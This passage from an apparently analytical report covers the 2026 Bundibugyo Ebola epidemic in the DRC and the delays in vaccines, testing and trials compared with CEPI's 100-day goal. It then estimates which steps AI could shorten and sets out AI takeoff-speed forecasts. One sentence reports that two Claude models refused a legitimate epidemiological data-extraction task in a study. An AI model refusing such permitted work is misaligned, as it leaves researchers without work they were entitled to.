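Bundibugyo's two earlier outbreaks were too small to attract similar investment, and between outbreaks there were no patients for an efficacy trial. Dalberg found essentially no funding dedicated to Bundibugyo countermeasures between 2012 and 2026. In January 2026, about three months before the epidemic began, CEPI and the European Union offered up to $27 million for vaccines against several filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses.

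IAVI, a nonprofit vaccine developer, already had a candidate vaccine that used the same carrier virus as Ervebo but with the Bundibugyo protein. In small studies, one dose protected all the monkeys vaccinated before infection and 83 per cent of those vaccinated afterwards. But nobody had made the vaccine to the standard needed for human trials, and WHO's advisers expected that to take seven to nine months. This candidate, which had the best animal results, would therefore be ready for trials between day 230 and day 290.

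### How early cases escaped notice

Health workers in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, began reporting unusual fevers in late April. Confirming the cause took four weeks, by Dalberg's count.

Much of the trouble came from GeneXpert, the automated PCR machine usually used on the front line of Ebola outbreaks. Its Ebola test detects Zaire ebolavirus but not Bundibugyo. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested early samples with it and got negative results, but a broader test later found the virus in them. A false negative like this can be worse than no test, because it gives doctors a reason to stop suspecting Ebola and send a patient home.

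Broader PCR tests existed, but mostly in reference laboratories that difficult terrain and armed conflict made hard to reach. On day 15 only one test in use near patients could detect Bundibugyo. It gave a result in about an hour but couldn't tell one Ebola species from another. Makers of several simpler rapid tests said their products would work, though some had checked this only by computer analysis. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) recommended none of these rapid tests.

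Testing then improved quickly. By day 100, WHO had listed three tests for emergency use, including one that runs on the same near-patient machine, according to IPPS's *Day 100* (2026). *Ebola at 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the number of testing laboratories had grown from one to 19. The response came closer to meeting the mission's target for tests than to meeting its other two targets.

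### From the emergency to an efficacy trial

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | −2 | The DRC declares an outbreak |
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| By 31 May | 14 | CEPI issues its first vaccine contracts |
| 2 July | 46 | The first patient joins a treatment trial |
| 24 July | 68 | Oxford announces the first human dose of its vaccine |
| 3 August | 78 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
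| 21 August | 96 | Ervebo doses arrive in the DRC |
| 25 August | 100 | No approved vaccine |
| 23 October | 159 | The Tumaini efficacy trial begins with Ervebo |
| 4 November | 171 | WHO's advisers recommend adding the Oxford and Moderna vaccines |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine enters Tumaini |

CEPI funded three vaccine candidates, each on a different platform: IAVI's, an mRNA vaccine from Moderna, and a viral-vector vaccine from Oxford and the Serum Institute of India. The Oxford vaccine uses the same technology as the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. CEPI initially committed up to $8.6 million to Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate receives CEPI backing* (2026).

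Once the Serum Institute of India had the starting materials, it needed 14 days to make enough drug substance, the vaccine's active ingredient, for Oxford's first trials. It continued production and by mid-July had stockpiled about 620,000 doses at its own and its funders' risk, as Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026) reports.

Sources disagree about when Tumaini began. Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026) reported on 23 October that the first participants had received their doses that day. An Associated Press photograph in ABC News' *1st person inoculated in trial for Ebola vaccine* (2026) shows a health worker preparing to vaccinate a participant on the same date. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) gives 26 October but is dated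 23 October, so the later date is almost certainly a mistake. It may come from Médecins Sans Frontières, Epicentre's parent charity, which publicised the vaccination on 26 October.

### Where the time went

The Oxford vaccine, the fastest of the three, fell behind CEPI's 100-day schedule at every stage.

| Milestone | CEPI's schedule | Oxford's vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| First human dose | Day 30 | Day 68 |
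| Evidence complete | Day 90 | Efficacy trial began on day 197 |
| Regulator's decision | Day 100 | None by day 197 |

#### Seed stock and animal studies

Manufacturers grow each batch of a viral-vector vaccine from a master seed stock, a tested supply of the vaccine virus. The Oxford team had to create one after the outbreak began. If the stock had already existed, the Serum Institute would not have had to wait for contracts and starting materials, and could have finished its 14 days of production around day 14. It would still have had to fill vials and test them.

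Animal studies also had to start almost from nothing. On day 15 Oxford had published no animal results for its Bundibugyo vaccine, and Moderna had very few for its own. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that CEPI had only limited access to the specialised laboratories at first and had to find new partners. Other laboratories already had blood samples from Ebola survivors and tests to use on them, but lost time arranging permission and transport to move samples across borders.

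Comparing this with COVID-19 suggests how much a head start matters. Oxford reached its first volunteer 84 days after WHO's declaration in 2020 and 68 days after the one in 2026. Moderna took 46 days in 2020 but 78 in 2026. Years of work on MERS had prepared it for a coronavirus, but it had no comparable work on Bundibugyo.

#### Trial approval

Oxford opened recruitment on 13 July but had to wait for a regulatory review before vaccinating anyone, according to the university's *World's first Phase I Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial launched* (2026). The longest delay came after the first human dose. WHO's advisers took 103 days to recommend the vaccine for the Tumaini trial, and 26 more days passed before the first participant received it, although hundreds of thousands of doses were already in storage.

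Ervebo shows the same problem more clearly because it was already licensed and stockpiled when the emergency began. In May, WHO's advisers opposed using it outside controlled research. On 31 July, day 75, they recommended a late-stage trial after new data suggested the vaccine might protect against Bundibugyo. Doses reached the DRC 21 days later, and the trial began 63 days after that.

On day 100 the trial's organisers were still writing its protocol and planning their submissions to regulators and ethics committees. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that they were still waiting for approval on 13 October. A protocol approved before the outbreak might have saved most of those 63 days. It would have saved less of the 75 days before that, because the advisers reasonably wanted some evidence that a Zaire vaccine could work.

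The treatment trial was much faster. It enrolled its first patient on day 46 and its 200th about 14 weeks after the outbreak's declaration, which IPPS calls a record for a randomised Ebola treatment trial. It tests remdesivir, an existing antiviral, and MBP134, an antibody mixture that doctors had given to patients during a Sudan virus outbreak in 2022. Both drugs had human safety data before anyone detected the epidemic.

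#### Money and insecurity

CEPI committed more than $60 million to vaccines within two weeks of the declaration, Kelland reports. By day 100 it needed another $128 million and warned, in an appeal to donors, that late-stage trials would otherwise face delays. African and international health agencies had asked for $518 million for the wider response, but only $333 million had been paid out. It isn't clear how many days of the trial's delay came from lack of money.

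The effect of insecurity is just as hard to measure in days. More than 100 armed groups operate in the region. The Red Cross and Red Crescent counted 11 violent incidents in the first 100 days, in which 12 volunteers were injured and an ambulance was set on fire. Fighting and mistrust make it harder to find patients and follow their contacts, and a vaccine trial in this epidemic also has to do both.

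### What Tumaini can find out

The Tumaini trial enrols people who were in contact with a newly confirmed patient in the previous 21 days. Everyone is offered a vaccine, but researchers choose at random who receives it on day 1 and who receives it on day 29, then compare how many people in each group fall ill. They can add new candidate vaccines or drop ones that fail. The trial also includes pregnant women and children, whom vaccine trials often leave out.

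A trial among contacts can show whether a vaccine works with far fewer people than a trial in the general population, because contacts are at much higher risk. Suppose 2,000 contacts join, and half are vaccinated straight away and half later. If 2 per cent of the delayed group fall ill before day 29, that group has 20 cases. A vaccine that prevents 80 per cent of cases would leave four in the group vaccinated straight away. An ineffective vaccine would produce a result at least that favourable less than once in 1,000 trials.

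Finding the contacts is the difficult part. In the two months before December, health workers followed up between 79 and 84 per cent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent. ABC News' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that new cases were still appearing among people nobody had listed as contacts. The trial can't enrol these people in time, and vaccinating contacts can't stop the chains of infection they belong to.

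The design may also suit some vaccines better than others. Animal studies of a related Marburg vaccine suggest that Oxford's vaccine may need two doses to work best. A contact who is already infected could fall ill before the second dose, so Tumaini might underestimate how well the vaccine would protect a nurse who received both doses months before exposure.

By day 100, Ebola had infected 160 health workers and killed 43. The DRC therefore received 50,000 doses of Ervebo for health and other frontline workers before the trial had a result, as well as 20,000 for the trial. Africa CDC supported this but acknowledged there was no reliable evidence that Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo. Workers who trust the vaccine may also take fewer precautions.

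### How fast the epidemic grew

Around day 100, the DRC had recorded about 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths. By 29 November the totals were 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). More than half of the confirmed deaths came after the mission's target date for having a vaccine ready.

The doubling time of the total over those 97 days is:

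doubling time = days elapsed / log₂(later total / earlier total)

= 97 / log₂(12,366 / 5,515) ≈ 83 days

Using WHO's counts for 26 August and 2 December instead gives 88 days. But a single figure does not show the large change during the epidemic. The table uses counts from Eastleigh Voice's *Scientists begin first human testing of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*, the Oxford Vaccine Group (2026), WHO, CEPI and Xinhua. The totals for 24 July and 13 September are rounded down, so the rows that use them are approximate.

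| Period | Confirmed cases | New cases a day | Doubling time of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July to 5 August | 2,500 to 3,973 | 123 | 18 days |
| 5 to 26 August | 3,973 to 5,794 | 87 | 39 days |
| 26 August to 13 September | 5,794 to 7,200 | 78 | 57 days |
| 13 September to 20 October | 7,200 to 9,704 | 68 | 86 days |
| 20 October to 2 December | 9,704 to 12,550 | 66 | 116 days |

The number of new cases a day has hardly changed since mid-September, so the epidemic is no longer growing exponentially and each patient is infecting about one other person on average. At 66 cases a day, the total would take about 190 days to double again.

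Some of the fast growth in reported cases in July may reflect laboratories catching up on untested samples. The later plateau could also be partly an illusion if insecurity keeps patients from getting tested. In December, WHO still described transmission as high and sustained, and the virus had spread to 69 health zones, up from 60 in late August.

### Faster than in West Africa

Scientists and health agencies moved much faster than they had in West Africa in 2014. CEPI estimates that news of the first case took about three months to reach WHO in the West African epidemic and less than two weeks in 2026. WHO then took 12 days to declare an emergency, compared with 138 in the earlier epidemic. The first volunteer received a vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. Lurie and Kelland say this took more than twice as long in West Africa, even though early work on a Zaire vaccine had already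 begun.

Under the 100 Days Mission, which counts from the declaration, the 2014 response would instead be the faster of the two. If the first dose in 2014 came a little over 160 days after the first report, it came only three or four weeks after the declaration, because the declaration was so late. In 2026 the first dose came almost ten weeks after the declaration.

The epidemic grew large despite the faster response. By December the DRC had confirmed about 45 per cent as many cases as the whole West African epidemic, and the Associated Press described it as the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history. Vaccines still in trials could do little to slow its growth. Helen Clark, who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, called for a dramatic increase in the scale and speed of the response. Her panel pointed to unpaid health workers, low public trust and a lack of basic health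 services. In the six weeks before day 100, 60 per cent of deaths happened outside treatment centres.

### A stress test or a neglected threat?

CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland that the epidemic was a "real-world stress test" of the mission and should not be seen as a failure. This was partly justified. Early in the response, she correctly predicted that vaccines were unlikely within 100 days and that the first could enter human trials as early as July. CEPI had also activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists within three days. One of its partners, the Uganda Virus Research Institute, could adapt tests and survivor samples it already had. A researcher there said the team would have been "just observing" without this preparation.

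The response missed the vaccine target by a wide margin, even though the virus belongs to one of the best-studied families on the mission's priority list. It also took longer than the 150 to 180 days that CEPI staff had estimated as a minimum for a virus that is related to a prototype but for which there is little human data.

Dalberg blames decisions made long before 2026. It argues that funders respond to the size of the last outbreak and neglect rare but recurring viruses. Bundibugyo had already caused two outbreaks in the same part of Africa, so another was foreseeable. CEPI largely agrees about the gaps, though it presents them as unfinished work.

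Dalberg's criticism relies partly on hindsight. Many rare viruses could cause the next outbreak, and after West Africa it made sense to deal with Zaire ebolavirus first. Developing a full vaccine for each of the others would cost tens of millions of dollars even if nothing went wrong. But much of the time lost in 2026 went on things that cost far less, such as a seed stock, basic animal studies and an approved trial protocol. CEPI's first commitment to Oxford, of up to $8.6 million, was for animal testing and other preparation for a first human trial. Spending a similar amount a few years earlier would have been a reasonable bet, even for a virus that might not have returned for another decade.

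### How much it says about a pandemic

CEPI set the 100-day goal for pandemic threats, and Bundibugyo is an imperfect stand-in for one. Because Ebola viruses spread mainly by contact, health workers can stop an outbreak by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. These measures ended the Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 without a vaccine. A respiratory virus could spread much faster and would be harder to contain this way. The DRC's case total slightly more than doubled in the 97 days after day 100, whereas infections that doubled every week would grow about 15,000-fold in the same time.

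Some obstacles would probably be smaller in a pandemic. Rich countries would be trying to protect their own people, so money would arrive sooner and regulators would have more reason to hurry. Researchers could also run trials in many peaceful countries at once, as they did in 2020. The epidemic therefore can't show that the mission would fail against a new coronavirus.

Other obstacles, such as manufacturing, would be larger in a pandemic. The 620,000 doses that the Serum Institute made by mid-July could meet much of the need in an epidemic where health workers vaccinate patients' contacts, but in a pandemic they would cover less than 0.01 per cent of the world's population. Making that many doses quickly is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that manufacturers could make billions.

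### When the doses already exist

Rwanda used stored doses of an experimental vaccine to begin vaccinating health workers within ten days of declaring its Marburg outbreak in 2024. In January 2025, researchers in Uganda began a trial of IAVI's vaccine against Sudan virus, another species of Ebola virus, four days after the country declared an outbreak. They had doses and a prepared protocol.

Marburg and Sudan viruses are also rare, and neither had an approved vaccine. In the DRC, people exposed to Bundibugyo waited until day 159 for a trial of a vaccine designed for another virus, and until day 197 for a trial of one designed for Bundibugyo. Doses of a Bundibugyo vaccine made beforehand would have removed the wait for seed stock and manufacturing, and developers could have done the early human trials before the outbreak. They would not have removed the whole difference, because Rwanda was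 also a much easier place to work than eastern DRC.

Doses can be ready before anyone knows whether they work. Dalberg notes that Sudan virus still had no approved vaccine in 2026, more than a year after Uganda started a vaccine trial in four days. A small outbreak may end before a trial has enough cases to show whether the vaccine works. But if doses are ready, health workers can get a possibly useful vaccine while the outbreak is still small, and researchers can start collecting evidence in the first week.

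## Which steps AI can shorten

How much time AI can save on each step depends on what limits that step. On day 100 of the Bundibugyo epidemic, the organisers of the vaccine trial were still writing its protocol. An AI model could probably have produced a usable draft in a day, but the organisers would still have needed approval from regulators and ethics committees, and health workers would have had to find people exposed to the virus in a conflict zone.

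| What limits the step | Examples | How AI could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and paperwork | Vaccine design, data analysis, trial protocols, applications to regulators | Doing much of the work |
| Laboratory work | Animal studies, sterility tests, measuring antibodies | Choosing better experiments, running robots |
| Human biology | Immune response, gap between doses, time to fall ill | Predicting a result instead of waiting for it |
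| Physical production | Growing cells, filling vials, building factories | Catching faults early, directing machines |
| Public decisions | Authorisation, consent, funding | Preparing the evidence that people need |

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest of it sets a minimum:

new time = unaffected time + (affected time / speed-up)

Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine took 326 days, of which trials took 199. If AI had made everything else ten times faster, including animal tests, the first doses and the final review, the other 127 days would have shrunk to about 13 and the total to 212. Making those steps a hundred times faster would have saved only 11 more days.

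The table applies the formula to three versions of the same timeline. The 30 days in the first row are a guess at how much of the time was spent on thinking and paperwork alone.

| What AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and paperwork (30 days) | 311 days | 299 days | 296 days | 296 days |
| Everything except trials (127 days) | 263 days | 212 days | 200 days | 199 days |
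| Everything except the late-stage trial (222 days) | 215 days | 126 days | 106 days | 104 days |

Today's AI models could plausibly achieve something like the first row. The last row would require researchers to predict volunteers' immune responses instead of waiting for them, and would still miss the 100-day target.

The same arithmetic applies to building programmes. A hypothetical vaccine plant takes five years, with 20 months of design, permits and documents followed by 40 months of construction, equipment, training and test production. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the plant takes 42 months. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the plant still takes about 40. With the first stage cut to two months, doubling the speed of the second would bring the total to 22 months, and finishing within a year would require making the second stage four times faster.

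The formula assumes that each step starts when the last one ends, so it can overstate the savings where steps overlap.

### Designing vaccines

Researchers have made clear progress in using AI to design antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. DIOSynVax, a company spun out of the University of Cambridge, used machine learning to combine features shared by the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. The University of Cambridge reports that in its first human trial, with 39 healthy volunteers, the resulting vaccine appeared safe and triggered immune responses to the human viruses and to related bat viruses.

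Neil Mabbott, an immunologist at the University of Edinburgh, writes in Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* that the immune responses were modest and that it is uncertain how long protection would last. Larger trials still have to show whether the vaccine prevents infection.

Much laboratory work also remains after the design stage. DIOSynVax's co-founder Jonathan Heeney says in Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* that AI can explore millions of combinations. His team might then make the best 10 to 20 as synthetic genes and test them in the laboratory. The company's next priority is a flu vaccine meant to last several seasons. It has finished the animal work, and manufacturing could begin next year if it secures funding, according to Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof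 of Concept* (2026).

CEPI's *AI projects* sets a goal of cutting design time from months to days. This would save little time for a familiar kind of virus, because Moderna and American government scientists designed a vaccine in only two days in 2020. It could save far more for a virus family where nobody knows which part of the virus to target. A better design could also save time later. A vaccine that worked after one dose instead of two would shorten both the trial and the wait for enough doses.

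AI may also help choose which strains to vaccinate against. IPPS reports that VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, outperformed WHO's choice of flu strains in nine of ten seasons. But researchers have decades of data on flu, and IPPS warns that models trained on incomplete data can fail against new threats.

### Reading data and writing documents

SecureBio provides some of the best evidence that AI saves work in routine surveillance. Its models cut the human workload of reviewing sequencing results by about 80 per cent, a fivefold speed-up of that step. If review takes one day of a seven-day process, the total falls to 6.2 days.

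AI was also in use in central Africa before the Bundibugyo epidemic. BEACON, a surveillance network that uses AI to track informal reports of disease, reported four clusters of suspected haemorrhagic fever in March and April 2026, before laboratories confirmed Bundibugyo in mid-May. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) reports that 35 people fell ill in Burundi and five died. Tests for more than 200 pathogens were negative, and investigators sent samples to the DRC for metagenomic sequencing. The results were still pending when the paper came out. Nobody publicly confirmed a cause for any of the four clusters.

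Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that these clusters belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak, and one was far from the others. Even so, the case shows the limits of a faster alert, because investigators already knew about the patients. They needed better tests and someone responsible for following up when the first tests found nothing.

Other results come from demonstrations. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that combines written evidence with forecasting models. In a case study, it detected signs of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official alert, while simpler methods barely responded. One success on past data is weak evidence of how many false alarms the system would raise in daily use. In *EpidemIQs* (2025), AI agents carried out 100 epidemic-modelling projects, from the initial question to a finished paper. Human experts reviewed five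 of the papers and gave them an average of 7.98 out of 10. The scores are encouraging, but officials would also need to know whether the papers' forecasts came true.

A harder test compared AI with epidemiologists who had already reviewed the literature on dangerous pathogens. Reviews like these supply the numbers behind early decisions, such as how many people each patient infects. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) ran five models on a collection of 16,248 articles. The models were fairly good at identifying articles with useful data but worse at copying the details correctly. No model averaged more than 0.67 on copying details, where a score of 1 means finding everything and adding nothing wrong. The researchers judged the models too unreliable to work unsupervised.

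Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the scores have probably risen. Two Claude models in the study also refused to do the task, and better reasoning won't necessarily fix that. A response team would want to discover such refusals before an emergency.

CEPI hopes to combine many of these uses in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI assistant for vaccine developers. CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes a secure system that would draw on virus genomes, trial results, safety monitoring and regulatory submissions. In July 2026, CEPI and its partners were still refining and testing the concept, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*. CEPI also wants AI to improve trial design and standardise the data that regulators review, but these are still aims, with no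 measured savings.

Trial planning could be the first step to benefit from better forecasts of where a disease will spread, because a trial in the wrong place can take months to record enough infections. In September CEPI awarded $3.9 million to three projects that combine laboratory, genetic and population-movement data to guide the Bundibugyo response and its vaccine trials. Even with a perfect forecast, researchers would need safe access to the places it identified.

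### Laboratories and factories

Robots can run experiments overnight and repeat them consistently, while AI chooses what to test next. IPPS thinks that Britain's plan to combine AI with autonomous laboratories could shorten development, but it doesn't estimate how many days the plan would save. Cells still take time to grow, and so do the contaminating microbes that a traditional sterility test detects. A test that detected microbes without growing them first could remove much of the two-week wait that Moderna faced in 2020, if regulators trusted it.

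In manufacturing, CEPI plans a system provisionally named the "CMC AI Engine" (chemistry, manufacturing and controls). Pharma Manufacturing reports that the first projects, due in the coming year, will apply AI to tasks such as predicting equipment failures, checking quality and transferring processes between factories. Process transfer looks especially promising because an AI assistant could answer many questions from staff at a new site that would otherwise go to the few experts who know the process.

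Preventing mistakes may save more time than speeding up production. Detecting contamination like that at Emergent's factory as early as the first batch would save far more time than making each batch slightly faster. Cleverer robots would probably help more with building and maintaining factories than with filling vials, which machines already do.

### Rentosertib: a fast start and an ordinary trial

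Insilico Medicine used AI to speed up the discovery of rentosertib, both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs become stiff and scarred. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that its records for producing a candidate from scratch are 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

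Insilico announced that the first patient in the final trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, and the company's plan takes four.

| Stage | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Follow the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 months |
| Produce initial results | December 2029 | 1 month |
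| Prepare the application | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulator's review | September 2030 | 6 months |

If AI made the last three stages instant, the plan would still take 38 months. Faster enrolment would save more time. With about 50 sites, each needs to enrol only one patient every four months, so more sites or better searches of medical records could speed up enrolment a great deal.

The year of follow-up is partly a choice too. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in an earlier trial, patients on one dose of the drug gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks. If researchers could show that results at 12 weeks reliably predict results at 52, the final trial could end about nine months sooner. But patients may take this drug for years, so regulators have good reason to ask whether the benefit lasts.

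Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost 11 years later. If finding the candidate took 18 months, doing it instantly would still leave more than nine years. A vaccine trial in a large outbreak can go much faster, as Pfizer and BioNTech's did, because volunteers are easier to recruit and infections happen quickly. Rentosertib is therefore a better guide to which stages AI shortens than to how long a vaccine would take.

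### Which waits are biology and which are choices?

The firmest limit is the immune response, which usually takes 14 to 21 days and which computing cannot shorten. If blood taken in the first few days after vaccination reliably predicted antibody levels weeks later, regulators could decide on a vaccine sooner, but each person vaccinated would still have to wait to be protected.

The gap between doses also reflects biology, since a second dose given too soon may work less well. Whether a vaccine needs a second dose depends on its design and on how much protection regulators require. Trials wait for infections to accumulate only to measure whether the vaccine works, so a trusted immune marker or a prepared challenge trial could replace much of that wait.

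Safety follow-up takes time partly because some side effects take weeks to appear, but the FDA's two-month period was a judgement about how much risk to accept. Better prediction could justify a shorter wait for reactions that scientists understand, though it would be less convincing for a reaction that nobody had seen before.

The table shows how much these choices matter. It uses CEPI's 30 days to prepare a vaccine and 10 days for the regulator's decision, and assumes that everyone joins the trial on the same day and that analysis takes no time.

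| Evidence before authorisation | Wait after first dose | Total with CEPI's 40 days | Total if AI cuts 40 days to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune response to one dose | 14 days | 54 days | 24 days |
| Immune response to two doses | 35 days | 75 days | 45 days |
| Two doses and two months' follow-up | 81 days | 121 days | 91 days |

Making preparation and review four times faster saves 30 days. Moving from the bottom row to the top saves 67 days without any AI, but gives regulators much less evidence. AI would help most if it could make the faster option in the top row as trustworthy as the slower one in the bottom row.

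Physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to harden, account for only a small part of a five-year build. Most of that time depends on the number of workers, the supply of equipment and the speed of permits, all of which a government can change with enough money and urgency.

Volunteers need time to understand a trial before they consent, and communities need reasons to trust the people running it. AI should not be used to remove that time, but it could translate information and answer questions in many languages.

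### How far could AI go?

Past trends may be a poor guide to future progress. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that accuracy in predicting the structure of the hardest proteins rose only from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that pace, reaching the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved would have taken until the 2070s, about half a century longer.

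#### Simulating the immune system

A similar advance in predicting immune responses would remove much of the waiting from vaccine trials. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Development of Vaccines and Immunotherapeutics* (2025) forecasts that computer models will replace animal tests and help predict protection during human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would phase out animal-testing requirements for antibody treatments and some other drugs, and encouraged developers to use computer models and laboratory-grown tissue instead.

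With a reliable simulation, developers could discard weak vaccines before making them and immediately choose the right dose. A small trial could then check the simulation's prediction while factories produced the vaccine. Even the first vaccine against a new virus might not need to wait for a trial to count infections.

But immune responses are harder to learn from than protein structures. They vary with age, health and past infections, and scientists have far fewer good measurements to train models on. Convincing evidence would come from a model's predictions, published before trials began, for many vaccines, including some against virus families it had not seen. The model would have to predict failures as well as successes. Checking its predictions of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would take health records from millions of vaccinated people.

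#### Vaccines made before the virus appears

Broad vaccines could save even more time. If a vaccine against all sarbecoviruses had already passed its trials, and governments had stored enough doses, health services could start vaccinating against a new virus from that group as soon as the doses reached them. Nobody would first have to design a vaccine, run a new efficacy trial or wait for factories to make doses. Health services could also vaccinate people years earlier, so that many were already immune when the virus appeared.

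IPPS likewise sees much of AI's value in work done between pandemics. Heeney told Clinical Research News that each of his team's vaccines would cover one virus family or group, so the world would need many of them. They will also take time to develop. The European Union's PREPAIR-VAC (2026), a four-year project on AI-driven vaccine design, began in October.

Flu offers the fairest early test of the approach because its strains keep changing. If a flu vaccine designed in 2027 and not updated since still prevented illness in 2030, that would be strong evidence that the approach works. For sarbecoviruses, scientists may have only animal studies and antibody measurements until a new sarbecovirus infects people.

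#### Robots that build factories

If robots could do most of the construction, installation and testing, the imaginary five-year plant would no longer have a 40-month minimum. Doing that work ten times faster would cut it to four months, and two months of paperwork would bring the total to six. Robots could also build more robots, so capacity might grow faster with each round.

A robot that performs one factory task well is weak evidence that robots could speed up the construction of vaccine plants. Much stronger evidence would be a complete plant that robots and a small human crew built in months and that passed inspection, especially if a second plant took less time. Manufacturers would also have to make the robots in large numbers beforehand, and a finished vaccine plant would still need lipids, filters and the other components that ran short in 2021. Robots would probably speed up the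 production of respirators and air filters sooner, because these are simpler to make and don't need a clinical trial for each new virus.

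## Can the work be finished during an AI takeoff lasting months?

Even if robots could build a vaccine plant in six months, it would come too late for a danger that arrived after three months. Whether people can safely wait for AI's help depends on how long takeoff lasts, how early in it AI makes a biological attack easier, and how much faster people can build by then. On current estimates, governments could wait until takeoff begins to expand existing surveillance networks and production lines, but they would need to start on new vaccine factories and prototype vaccines years earlier.

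### How long could takeoff last?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, AI goes from automating its developers' programming to superintelligence in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now give more weight to slower progress. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives a median of two years between the two milestones and roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts his odds at 30 per cent for less than one year and 60 per cent for less than three.

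The group counts programming as automated when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Automated programming probably comes before human-level research, so a takeoff measured from human-level research would be somewhat shorter than these figures.

Much of the range comes from uncertainty about whether AI research would feed on itself. Better AI researchers would produce better AI, which would speed up research again, but good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose AI's boost to research takes *T* months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take:

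total time = *T* × (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*)

If the first doubling takes four months and each one is 30 per cent shorter than the last (*b* = 0.7), ten doublings take 13 months. If each is 20 per cent longer (*b* = 1.2), they take 104 months, or almost nine years. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* used a *b* close to 0.7. In the newer model's median case, *b* is 1.2 when only the AI's research judgement improves, though the doublings still get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. The full model also includes growing computing power and better programming, so its takeoffs are faster than this calculation suggests.

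*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought, estimates how much such a feedback loop could speed up AI progress. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would happen within one year, and about 40 per cent that it would happen within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 per cent within one year and 10 per cent within four months. Davidson's earlier model predicted a slower takeoff. It predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

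These numbers are less precise than they look. A reader commenting on the Forethought paper on LessWrong objected that it did far too little to stress how crude its estimates were. Kokotajlo says much the same about his own group's work, and he trusts its estimates of takeoff speed less than its estimates of when takeoff will start.

AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update treats very fast takeoffs as less likely because it allows for the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better method. One of its forecasters also added a 25 per cent chance that overlooked steps would keep AI from reaching expert level across the board in under six months. But the same forecaster thinks that taking more than five years to reach that level becomes "quite unlikely" if AI also speeds up chip design and production.

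All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, but governments could slow them down. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues for "Plan A", a verified agreement between the United States and China that would stretch the takeoff over about a decade. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, the start of takeoff, is the end of 2028, but that date could easily move. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his forecast for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Because the forecasts shift by more than the length of a short takeoff, nobody can use them to plan to the month.

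### When would the danger begin?

The end of takeoff is not necessarily the deadline for biological defences. Three dates matter:

- **First help:** a leading AI model could materially help someone carry out a biological attack.
- **Wide access:** models with that ability are available to almost anyone.
- **End of takeoff:** AI is far beyond human ability in research.

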